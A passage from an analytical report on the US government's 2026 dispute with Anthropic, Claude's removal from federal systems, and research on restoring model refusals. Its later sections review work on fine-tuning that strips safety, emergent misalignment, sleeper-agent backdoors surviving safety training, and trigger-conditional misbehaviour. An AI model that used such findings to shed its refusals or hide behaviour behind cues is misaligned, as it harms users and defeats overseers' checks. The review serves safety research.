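Lin also cited the government's statement that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. If she was right, the Pentagon would see even a developer that accepts "all lawful uses" as a potential risk, because the developer still trains the next model.

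Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. According to Reason, she concluded that the law did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not decide whether it violated the company's freedom of speech. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her at the May hearing as finding no "evidence of maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show that Anthropic had a bad motive, and as calling the designation "a spectacular overreach".

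The majority's ruling could make revocation riskier for other developers. If restrictions trained into a model can help justify excluding its supplier, a developer that restores old refusals in its next model gives the Pentagon a similar argument. Section 4713 might protect the developer because it requires the Pentagon to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and declining the new model seems to be such a measure. But the Pentagon could argue that it needs the supplier's improvements and cannot stay with an old model indefinitely.

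### The case against a supplier's veto

The government's broader argument is that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

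Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a critical supplier that takes the business and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because the military then can't be certain what it will be able to do.

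This argument is strong where a vendor can change a model during use. A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work the next day, and voters can't remove the executives of a private company. If several suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer might also have to check every list before combining their products.

It applies less well to Claude Gov. Anthropic's two prohibitions were general rules that the Pentagon knew about in advance, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he told officials he knew of no operation the restrictions had obstructed. The Pentagon could plan around the two rules, seek to renegotiate them or buy another model, much as it does with a weapon whose manufacturer has specified safe operating limits.

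Contractual limits still affect what people do. A defence contractor that has promised not to use Claude for a certain purpose may refuse a military request because it fears a lawsuit, and the military would then lose the capability just as if the model had declined. The Pentagon was entitled to consider this when choosing a supplier. Neither Lin nor Anthropic argued otherwise, and Anthropic's brief lists several ordinary ways to end the relationship, including terminating contracts for the government's convenience and having a main contractor drop a subcontractor.

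The disagreement is therefore about what the Pentagon may do to a supplier whose terms it dislikes. At one hearing, Lin told a government lawyer that his argument seemed to cover any technology vendor that is "stubborn and insists on certain terms and asks annoying questions", which she considered "a pretty low bar". Anthropic made the related point that Congress had in mind a Russian antivirus company, Kaspersky, and two Chinese telecommunications companies, Huawei and ZTE, when it passed section 4713. Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under that section.

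### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier precedents, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

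Others have criticised how broadly the majority read the law. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision, although Congress's statements suggest it had different threats in mind.

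The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition as of early December. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). That is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

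Lin's decision doesn't cancel the section 4713 designation, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under it unless the D.C. Circuit changes its ruling. The section gives the heads of other federal agencies the same power. If the ruling stands, a developer that plans to restore refusals in a civilian agency's next model may have to consider the risk of exclusion there too.

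## Removing Claude from government systems in 2026

The government, unlike Anthropic, can take Claude Gov off a classified network, and it did so in 2026. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Civilian agencies that used Claude as a hosted service cut it off within hours or days. The Pentagon, whose contractors had built Claude into military software, took about seven months.

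The customer ordered the removal, so these dates show how fast a model can leave government systems when their operators want it gone, but they don't show that a developer could have forced the same result. The order also ended all of Claude's work for the agencies, whereas a developer revoking a relaxed permission would usually want to keep the rest of the service running.

### Civilian agencies

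Under a 2025 deal called OneGov, agencies could buy Claude for Government for $1 a year. GSA (2025) advertised access to Anthropic's newest models "with continuous updates", which suggests a hosted service that an agency could leave by closing a connection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded how quickly several agencies acted:

| Date | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
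| 27 February | GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform for testing AI tools |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude, effective immediately |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use, and had no Anthropic models available by the end of the week |
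| 3 March | Veterans Affairs | Suspended access to Claude for Government until it received further guidance |

GSA also ended the OneGov deal itself on 27 February, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

Agencies could cut off access to Claude through systems they controlled, without any action by Anthropic. GSA turned off the models on its own platform. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks, which stop employees from reaching Anthropic's tools but leave them running for everyone else. A developer that hosts a model can also cut off a customer, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit, so either side can end hosted access quickly.

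Some agencies had only suspended Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told its staff that it had "temporarily disabled" access and asked its technology chiefs to identify alternatives without making changes yet, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. This difference later affected Anthropic's claim that the agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. On that claim, Judge Lin ruled against eight civilian agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Claude, but not against five others, including HHS and Veterans Affairs, whose steps did not clearly amount to a final decision. All thirteen lost on Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

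The disruption depended on whether an agency had another model ready. Treasury told FedScoop that about 100 of its engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding, and that they moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google. The personnel office was still trying Claude out. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* reported that the State Department had designed its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, and switched it from Claude to OpenAI. NASA had one chatbot based on Claude and planned another, and FedScoop could not tell whether the agency had a substitute for either. NASA promised only to meet the six-month deadline that Trump had set for some agencies.

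Agencies also had Claude inside other companies' products, where it was harder to find. The cybersecurity centre at Veterans Affairs used an Andesite AI product that accessed Claude through Amazon Bedrock. An agency could block Claude's website without disabling such a product. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, a figure it called almost certainly an undercount. Some inventories don't name the model behind a tool, and others may list only the cloud company that supplies it.

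### Access after the March injunction

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order on 26 March. The injunction took effect a week later and covered 17 agencies, which Kilpatrick Townsend lists in *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*.

GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its status before 27 February, including its place on GSA's purchasing schedule and in GSA's own chat tool. HHS employees were told by email that they could use Claude again and that their earlier conversations and data were still there, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that the department's deputy chief AI officer had told staff on the day of the order that the department would preserve their user history.

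The evidence for Treasury, the personnel office and Veterans Affairs is more general. On 6 April the government filed a report with the court certifying that it had complied. According to *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026), the government said in the report that agencies had restored access to Anthropic's products across systems and contracts, and had told contractors to reinstate them. Mayrell's summary doesn't describe each agency separately.

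However, the injunction did not require former users to return to Claude. Treasury's engineers already had other coding tools, and one of Anthropic's business partners had switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

HHS disabled Claude for about five weeks, then restored it with everything still in place. A developer that turns off an agency's relaxed access but keeps the permissive model and the old settings could likewise restore the permission in a day if it changed its mind, or if a court or the customer pressed it to. To make the revocation hard to undo, the developer would have to delete the model or the settings.

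### The Pentagon's deadline slips

Trump's order gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* explained that the military had already embedded it in its platforms. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The instruction also covered defence contractors. Live in the Future's *Pentagon AI vendor concentration paradox* reports that a later Pentagon memo said mission-critical systems could be exempted, but it is a blog post and a weak source.

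In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) suspended one of the legal grounds for the removal, but it left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. The Pentagon told the court that it would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). So from April, the Pentagon was partly exercising an ordinary customer's right to change supplier.

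Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. It missed the deadline. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven, the military's main data platform, had moved "months ago", he said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

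The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), summarizing the BBC story in Korean in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, writes that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but found Claude in several systems. 정 puts the delay at about two months, though the dates suggest closer to five weeks.

Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and Sankar's company was responsible for Maven, so both had reasons to describe the change as quick and easy.

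The government remained interested in Anthropic after Claude's removal. The White House had considered an executive order to remove the company from government entirely, but agencies began testing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, during the dispute, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

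### Why Maven took longer

The Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. An official quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems that the military used to analyse data. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reported that US forces were also using Maven, with Claude inside, in their campaign against Iran. If the Pentagon had switched Claude off in February, it would have lost part of a working system during a war, with fewer old systems to fall back on.

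*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (Jeans and Stone, Reuters, 2026) gives the best public account of the technical problem. Two people familiar with Maven said that it used many prompts and workflows built with "Claude code". One source said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. This suggests that Maven needed Claude to run, because software that was only written with Anthropic's coding tool could have kept running without Claude.

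In a hypothetical workflow, for example, Maven gives Claude a field report and asks for the place, time and vehicle type, always in the same order, and a second program puts the answer on a map. A new model might write the time differently or leave out a field when the report is unclear. The second program could then fail or, worse, put the vehicle in the wrong place. Palantir's engineers would have to rewrite the prompt, run it on old reports and compare the results before an analyst could rely on the workflow. They would have to do the same for every workflow that used Claude.

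The Pentagon also had few replacements ready. In February, Claude was one of the few models available for classified work, through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's software, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. An official told Semafor that xAI's Grok was already on board and that other companies were close to agreements. Those models still had to pass the Pentagon's testing.

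According to Reuters reporting summarised by DIGIT, some Pentagon staff considered Claude better than the alternatives and did not want to switch, and one expected replacing it to take months. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. These are impressions from people on different sides of the decision, and neither account includes test results.

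Most of the seven months therefore probably went into replacing Claude rather than removing it. An administrator can stop a model in minutes if disruption is acceptable. Revoking one permission by installing a stricter version of the same model would be easier than Palantir's task, because the prompts would already suit that family of models. Workflows that relied on the permission would still fail, and the customer would first have to find them.

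Michael concluded instead that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. Its classified systems now use several. This protects the military if a supplier falls behind or leaves, but it also gives less leverage to any developer that wants to restore a limit. If one model starts refusing a task, the platform can send it to another company's model, much as StateChat moved from Claude to an OpenAI model.

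### Pressure to keep supplying

While removing Claude, the government also insisted that Anthropic keep supplying the model. The first threat came before the removal order, when Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act at his meeting with Amodei on 24 February. The Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders, and the Pentagon would have used it to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave this account, and the government did not dispute it.

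Three days later, Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead. Lin thought the designation, which would treat the company as a danger, was hard to reconcile with the earlier option, which would treat it as essential.

In his post on 27 February, Trump also warned that Anthropic had "better get their act together, and be helpful during this phase out period", or he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic would continue its services to the Pentagon for up to six months. PPC Land noted that neither post cited a law that gave its author this power. Anthropic argued before the D.C. Circuit that it was contradictory to require the company to keep providing Claude while banning other contractors from using it.

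Anthropic had already offered the help that Trump demanded. During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly told the Pentagon that Anthropic would help it switch from Claude if it decided another supplier suited it better. Anthropic never tried to leave early, so nobody learned whether the government could have stopped it.

The threats would have mattered most for the services that Anthropic could switch off. It could not shut down Claude Gov on a classified network, so it could have withheld only technical support and its next models. On a service it hosted, it could have ended an agency's access the same day. A developer that can end a customer's access is therefore more likely to be ordered not to do so.

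An order under the Act might have changed Claude Gov very little, because the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms that the government could have overridden without altering the model. The situation would be different if a developer had trained refusals into a new version and the government wanted the old behaviour back. If the Pentagon still had the old version, it could keep using it. Otherwise, the government would have to order the company's engineers to train a model they objected to, and it is unclear whether the Act allows that.

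### What happens to the installed copies

An agency that stops using a hosted model has no weights to return, but on a classified network the weights are stored on a server that Anthropic can't reach, and they may remain there after the last user has moved to ChatGPT. If someone restarted that copy a year later, it would have the same permissions it had in February.

Software licences often require the customer to delete its copies when the contract ends, and some also require a signed statement that it has done so. For a model like Claude Gov, a thorough deletion would have to cover the running copy, the stored files used to start it, the backups, and any copies engineers made for testing. A signed statement would not let Anthropic verify the deletion, but it would give the company someone to hold responsible if a copy turned up later.

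The public accounts of the removal don't establish that anyone erased the weights. According to Lin, the instruction of 5 March required Pentagon offices to "remove" Anthropic's products from systems and networks. Her summary mentions neither backups nor a certificate of deletion. Michael said work had "transitioned", and Sankar said a model had been replaced. An operator could do all of that by switching Maven to a new model and leaving the old one in storage. The supply contracts may well contain a duty to delete Claude Gov, since Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to want one.

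Lin's injunction gave the government eleven days to describe and certify the steps it had taken to restore Claude, and the government met the deadline. A contract could require the same kind of statement about deletion, signed by whoever runs the classified servers.

Amazon, rather than the Pentagon, might have held the model's weights, because one route to Claude on classified networks was through Amazon's top-secret cloud. Intelligence agencies had also used Claude since 2024. If several agencies shared one stored copy, Amazon could have cut off the Pentagon's access and kept the copy for the others. The Pentagon could then have truthfully reported that it no longer used Claude while the weights of the more permissive model remained on a government cloud.

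Deleting the weights would not remove what Claude had already produced. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. If Claude had written part of a targeting program in 2025, the program would still run after Claude was removed. Similarly, a military unit whose permission to use a model for attack code is revoked keeps the code the model has already written.

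## Experiments on restoring refusals by retraining

A developer that has trained a relaxed permission into a model's weights can restore the old refusals in three ways. It can reissue the original model if it kept a copy, remove the adapter if it stored the relaxation in one (a small set of extra weights), or train the relaxed model further until it refuses again. The first two methods bring back a model the developer already knows, but further training creates a new one, so the developer has to find out how closely its refusals match the old ones.

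In each case somebody still has to install the result, and on classified networks the government must first approve a replacement model.

### Reissuing the original or removing an adapter

Reissuing the original model restores every refusal, because its weights haven't changed. But the customer also loses whatever else it gained from the later training. For example, an agency that switched from Claude Gov back to an ordinary Claude model would probably lose Claude Gov's better handling of classified material.

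Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a widely used kind of adapter. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called matrices, and ordinary retraining may change every number in them. With LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes an original matrix W0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W0. The model then uses the sum:

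W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many as W0. The rank limits how complicated a change the adapter can make, but Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were often enough. For the largest version of GPT-3, they cut the file needed for each customised model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

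Training doesn't change W0, so a developer that keeps the adapter separate can remove it and get W0 back exactly. Some developers instead merge the adapter by computing W once and storing only the result, because a merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA from W undoes the merge, but it can leave small errors because computers store numbers with limited precision. With three significant digits, 9.96 + 0.07 rounds to 10.0, and subtracting 0.07 gives 9.93 instead of 9.96. These errors would probably change few answers, but a developer that keeps the original file can restore the model exactly.

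Removing an adapter also removes everything else the model learned through it. A developer could train one adapter for classified documents and another for the relaxed permission, and later remove only the second. This would work best if neither adapter depended on the other. It isn't publicly known whether Claude Gov or OpenAI's government models use adapters.

### OpenAI's retraining of a misaligned GPT-4o

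Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training can quickly reverse emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. For instance, a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code may go on to recommend crimes to somebody who needs money.

The team retrained this model on either secure code or correct health advice, and tested it on 44 prompts that tend to draw out malicious answers. Training on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous case. Training on health advice for the same number of steps reduced it to 0.5%.

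Recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original rates after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another field seem to have suppressed the general misbehaviour but left more of the tendency to write insecure code. A developer that wants a model to stop writing attack code should therefore retrain it on requests for attack code, rather than rely on refusals about other subjects.

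Wang and colleagues cautioned that light retraining may not fix every misaligned behaviour. Their model also differs from a government variant, which should answer a military planner's lawful questions without suggesting crimes such as bank robbery. The "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI uses for internal evaluations is a closer match. OpenAI filtered refusals out of that model's training data and then rewarded it for answering every request.

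The helpful-only model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Some of these answers suggested suicide to vulnerable users, which OpenAI hadn't known the model did. Training a model never to refuse can evidently have side effects, and a developer that restores the refusals should check whether the side effects are gone too. The retraining experiment used the insecure-code model, so it doesn't show how easily the helpful-only model would learn to refuse.

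### Restoring refusals with a few examples

Most experiments on refusals use small open models, which researchers can retrain freely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of further training could remove most refusals from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even harmless training data weakened the refusals somewhat. The team tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. Later researchers have often used the same set of requests.

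Refusals are also easy to restore. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that answered none of the harmful requests, then trained them further on harmless instructions. After 100 harmless examples, one Llama version answered 85.7% of the harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero. With 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General performance mostly held up, though one version lost 10.6 points on a reading comprehension test.

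Guo and colleagues argue that the weakened model still detects harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. They copied the final layer's internal state from the refusing model into the weakened one while both processed the same prompt. This restored 96.9% of the refusing model's preference for declining over complying. Forcing answers to begin with an apology lowered the 85.7% rate to 34.9% without any retraining. Neither step should have worked so well if the model could no longer detect harmful requests.

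Unlike these models, a government variant has refusals that its developer weakened on purpose. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Safety at One Shot*. They trained three open models on 100 harmful questions with full answers, then retrained each for ten passes on a single safety example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. An algorithm had picked this example from 256 candidates. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

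| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

After retraining, all three models refused more than they had originally. Revocation is meant to restore the earlier limit, so an agency that had agreed to the public model's limits would get a stricter model than it had accepted, though the extra refusals would be welcome if safety were the only aim. The retrained models did almost as well as before on maths, database queries and conversation summaries. But even an overcautious model would refuse few of those tasks, so the scores can't rule out new refusals of legitimate questions.

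*Safety at One Shot* also tests GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model. Training it on database queries had raised the share of harmful requests it answered from zero to 12.4%, and training it on ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts, brought the share back to zero. However, the database training had reduced refusals only slightly and by accident, so this is weaker evidence about a large model that its developer has deliberately made permissive.

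### Editing the weights without retraining

A developer can also try to restore refusals by adding a calculated change to the model's weights. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, subtracted the weights of an unsafe version of Llama 2 from those of the safe version. They called the difference a safety vector and added half of it to models that had lost refusals during other training. The average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models trained with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully retrained ones.

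Later work found weaknesses in this technique, known as task arithmetic. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) reported that it was much less effective on badly compromised models, so it may also work poorly on a deliberately relaxed one. *EnchTable* (2025) described fundamental limits in its stability and in how well it transfers to other models and tasks.

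A newer method makes a more selective change. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts with its activity on harmless ones. From the difference they derived a "refusal direction", r, in the original model. They then edited the weights of the later model so that a layer's output h becomes:

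h + βr

The size of β depends on how closely the activity resembles the pattern that harmful prompts produce. It should be large for a request to build a bomb and near zero for a request to summarise a report, so the model needs no separate classifier to decide when to refuse.

The results varied by field. A version of Gemma 2 trained on finance answered 71.8% of harmful financial requests before the edit and 7.0% after it. For a medical version of Llama 2, the rate fell from 28.8% to 11.6%, but for a financial version of the same model it fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. A developer couldn't assume that an edit that worked in medicine would also work for military questions.

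Chhabra and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 harmless instructions to see whether they had become overcautious. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. With SafeMERGE, an existing technique for repairing retrained models, they rose by 15 points on average.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted individual internal features in four open models without changing the weights. This returned misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour, but whoever runs the system could remove such an adjustment.

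### Incomplete recovery

Retraining was much less reliable in some experiments. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed safety training from four open models, then tried to restore it in two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They compared six training methods and tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, restored the most safety overall but reduced Llama's general performance. Some other combinations of methods left a model less safe than it was before retraining.

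The researchers also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of removal and repair. The repaired model tended to become less safe with each round, and its general performance declined modestly. A developer that kept granting and revoking a permission by retraining the same copy might do similar damage, which it could avoid by starting from the stored original each time.

The training data may explain why these repairs worked less well than the single example in *Safety at One Shot*. That example was an explicit refusal, whereas *The Art of (Mis)alignment* used general safety data, in which the preferred answer only has to be less harmful than the alternative. Training on explicit refusals may restore refusals more quickly, but it also seems more likely to make the model refuse too much.

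*The Art of (Mis)alignment* also found that the subjects on which a repaired model stayed weak depended mainly on the repair data, and less on the training method or the original model. If the repair data contain little about surveillance, a developer shouldn't expect the old refusals about surveillance to return.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts some doubt on the very fast recoveries. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once. The researchers then evened out superficial differences in the training data while keeping its meaning, and found that they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. They concluded that the behaviour may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. These experiments concerned general misalignment, so they don't directly contradict the results on refusals. Still, a developer should repeat a quick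 repair with differently written examples before trusting it.

### Behaviour that survives retraining

A retrained model can pass an ordinary safety test and still show the old behaviour under particular conditions. In the best-known example, the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers taught models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that some of the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models against prompts designed to provoke the behaviour could make them better at recognising the cue without removing the behaviour it triggered.

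Later findings are mixed. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that further training on harmless examples can erase a behaviour previously trained into a model. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), researchers taught models useful behaviours that depended on a cue. These behaviours often survived further training on general instructions but could weaken after training on computer code, which differed more from what the models had learned before. Whether a trained behaviour lasts therefore seems to depend on the content of later training as well as the amount.

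The developer of a government variant wouldn't normally hide a cue in the model, but one can arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, as a developer might when trying to repair a model. The models could then behave well on the standard questions, but even after all 10,000 examples, misaligned behaviour could return when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code.

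In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and the harmless conversations in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when an instruction to answer in the Python format came first. Adding harmless data generally made misbehaviour less common with this cue too, but didn't eliminate it.

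Suppose a developer relaxed a model by training it on thousands of intelligence reports, each with a classification marking at the top, and later retrained it on refusals written as ordinary chat. The model might then refuse a plain question about breaking into a server but answer the same question under a "SECRET" heading. Nobody has published a test for this on a government variant, but the insecure-code results are a good reason to run one. The developer should include the document types, jargon and formats used for the relaxation in both the retraining and the tests of the restored model.

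### How closely the test models resemble government variants

Most of these experiments used models with seven to nine billion parameters (weights). Guo and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their findings apply to the largest models. The tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are some evidence that quick recovery isn't limited to small models, though both models are old by late 2026 and neither is a government variant.

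*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest published substitute. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote questions that a soldier might legitimately ask, and the researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones. Outright refusals reached 98.2% in one case. Models also deflected up to 21.3% of the questions, neither answering directly nor openly declining. The researchers then removed refusals from an open model with 20 billion parameters that had already received military training. This raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. The researchers wanted a model that never refuses, so their results are evidence about removing a military model's refusals rather than restoring them.

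*ARMOR 2025* (2026) reports much lower refusal rates on military questions. Its test scores models on whether they answer correctly, and even the model that refused most often declined only nine questions, or 1.7%. The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they should treat detainees. A refusal rate therefore depends as much on the questions as on the model, so a developer can only compare rates from the same test.

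Real relaxations may also be harder to reverse than the experimental ones, because the researchers weakened refusals with brief extra training. A developer might instead leave refusals out of a government variant's safety training entirely, as OpenAI did with the helpful-only GPT-4o. Such a model might still quickly learn to refuse if, as Guo and colleagues argue, it already recognises harmful requests from its initial training on large amounts of text. They didn't test a model trained this way.

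A government developer may also want to restore a subtler limit. The experiments mostly used plainly harmful requests, which the model should always refuse. A model for a cyber-defence agency might have to explain how a captured virus spreads but refuse to write a new virus that spreads the same way. Training on ten short apologies is unlikely to teach it that distinction.

Unlike academic researchers, a developer has the original model, the data that taught it to refuse, and enough computing power to repeat that training, so it isn't limited to ten examples. It can probably restore most refusals, but finding the ones that are still missing is harder.

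### Measuring whether the refusals have returned

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives three versions of a model the same 500 sensitive prompts. The original refuses 200 of them, or 40%. The relaxed version refuses 20, or 4%. The retrained version refuses 185, or 37%.

If the 500 prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, the developer can estimate the uncertainty in the last figure. The usual 95% interval is:

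0.37 ± 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 500) = 0.37 ± 0.042

The retrained model's true refusal rate is therefore probably between about 33% and 41%. The original's 40% falls within this range, so the test provides no clear evidence that the two models refuse at different rates. It doesn't show that the rates are equal either. The original's rate also has a margin of error, and the retrained model might refuse several percentage points less often.

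Matching averages can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose the 500 prompts cover five subjects, with 100 prompts on each:

| Subject | Original refuses | Relaxed model refuses | Retrained model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attack code | 60 | 2 | 15 |
| Explosives | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| Tracking individuals | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Interrogation | 30 | 4 | 35 |
| Military planning | 20 | 5 | 25 |
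| Total | 200 | 20 | 185 |

If the developer wanted to revoke help with attack code, it has largely failed. The agency's retrained model still writes most of the attack code it should refuse. It refuses only 15 of those prompts, where the original refused 60, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The overall refusal rate looks right because the model now refuses more of everything else, including planning questions it should answer.

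Real experiments contain gaps of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues found that as they added insecure code, misbehaviour on some questions rose and then fell, although the average rose steadily. A developer should therefore compare the original and retrained models prompt by prompt. In the hypothetical test, the retrained model answers at least 45 requests for attack code that the original refused, and a person can read those answers to judge how much they help. Some may be deflections, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

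The developer also needs a separate set of harmless prompts, like the 1,000 that Chhabra and colleagues used, to detect false refusals. It should give the model each sensitive prompt several times, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

Even if the retrained model gave no forbidden answers to 500 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, an agency that sent 10,000 such requests a day might get about 60 forbidden answers. The estimate also applies only to requests like those in the sample, so a format or cue that the developer didn't test might still draw forbidden answers.

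### Further training after the refusals return

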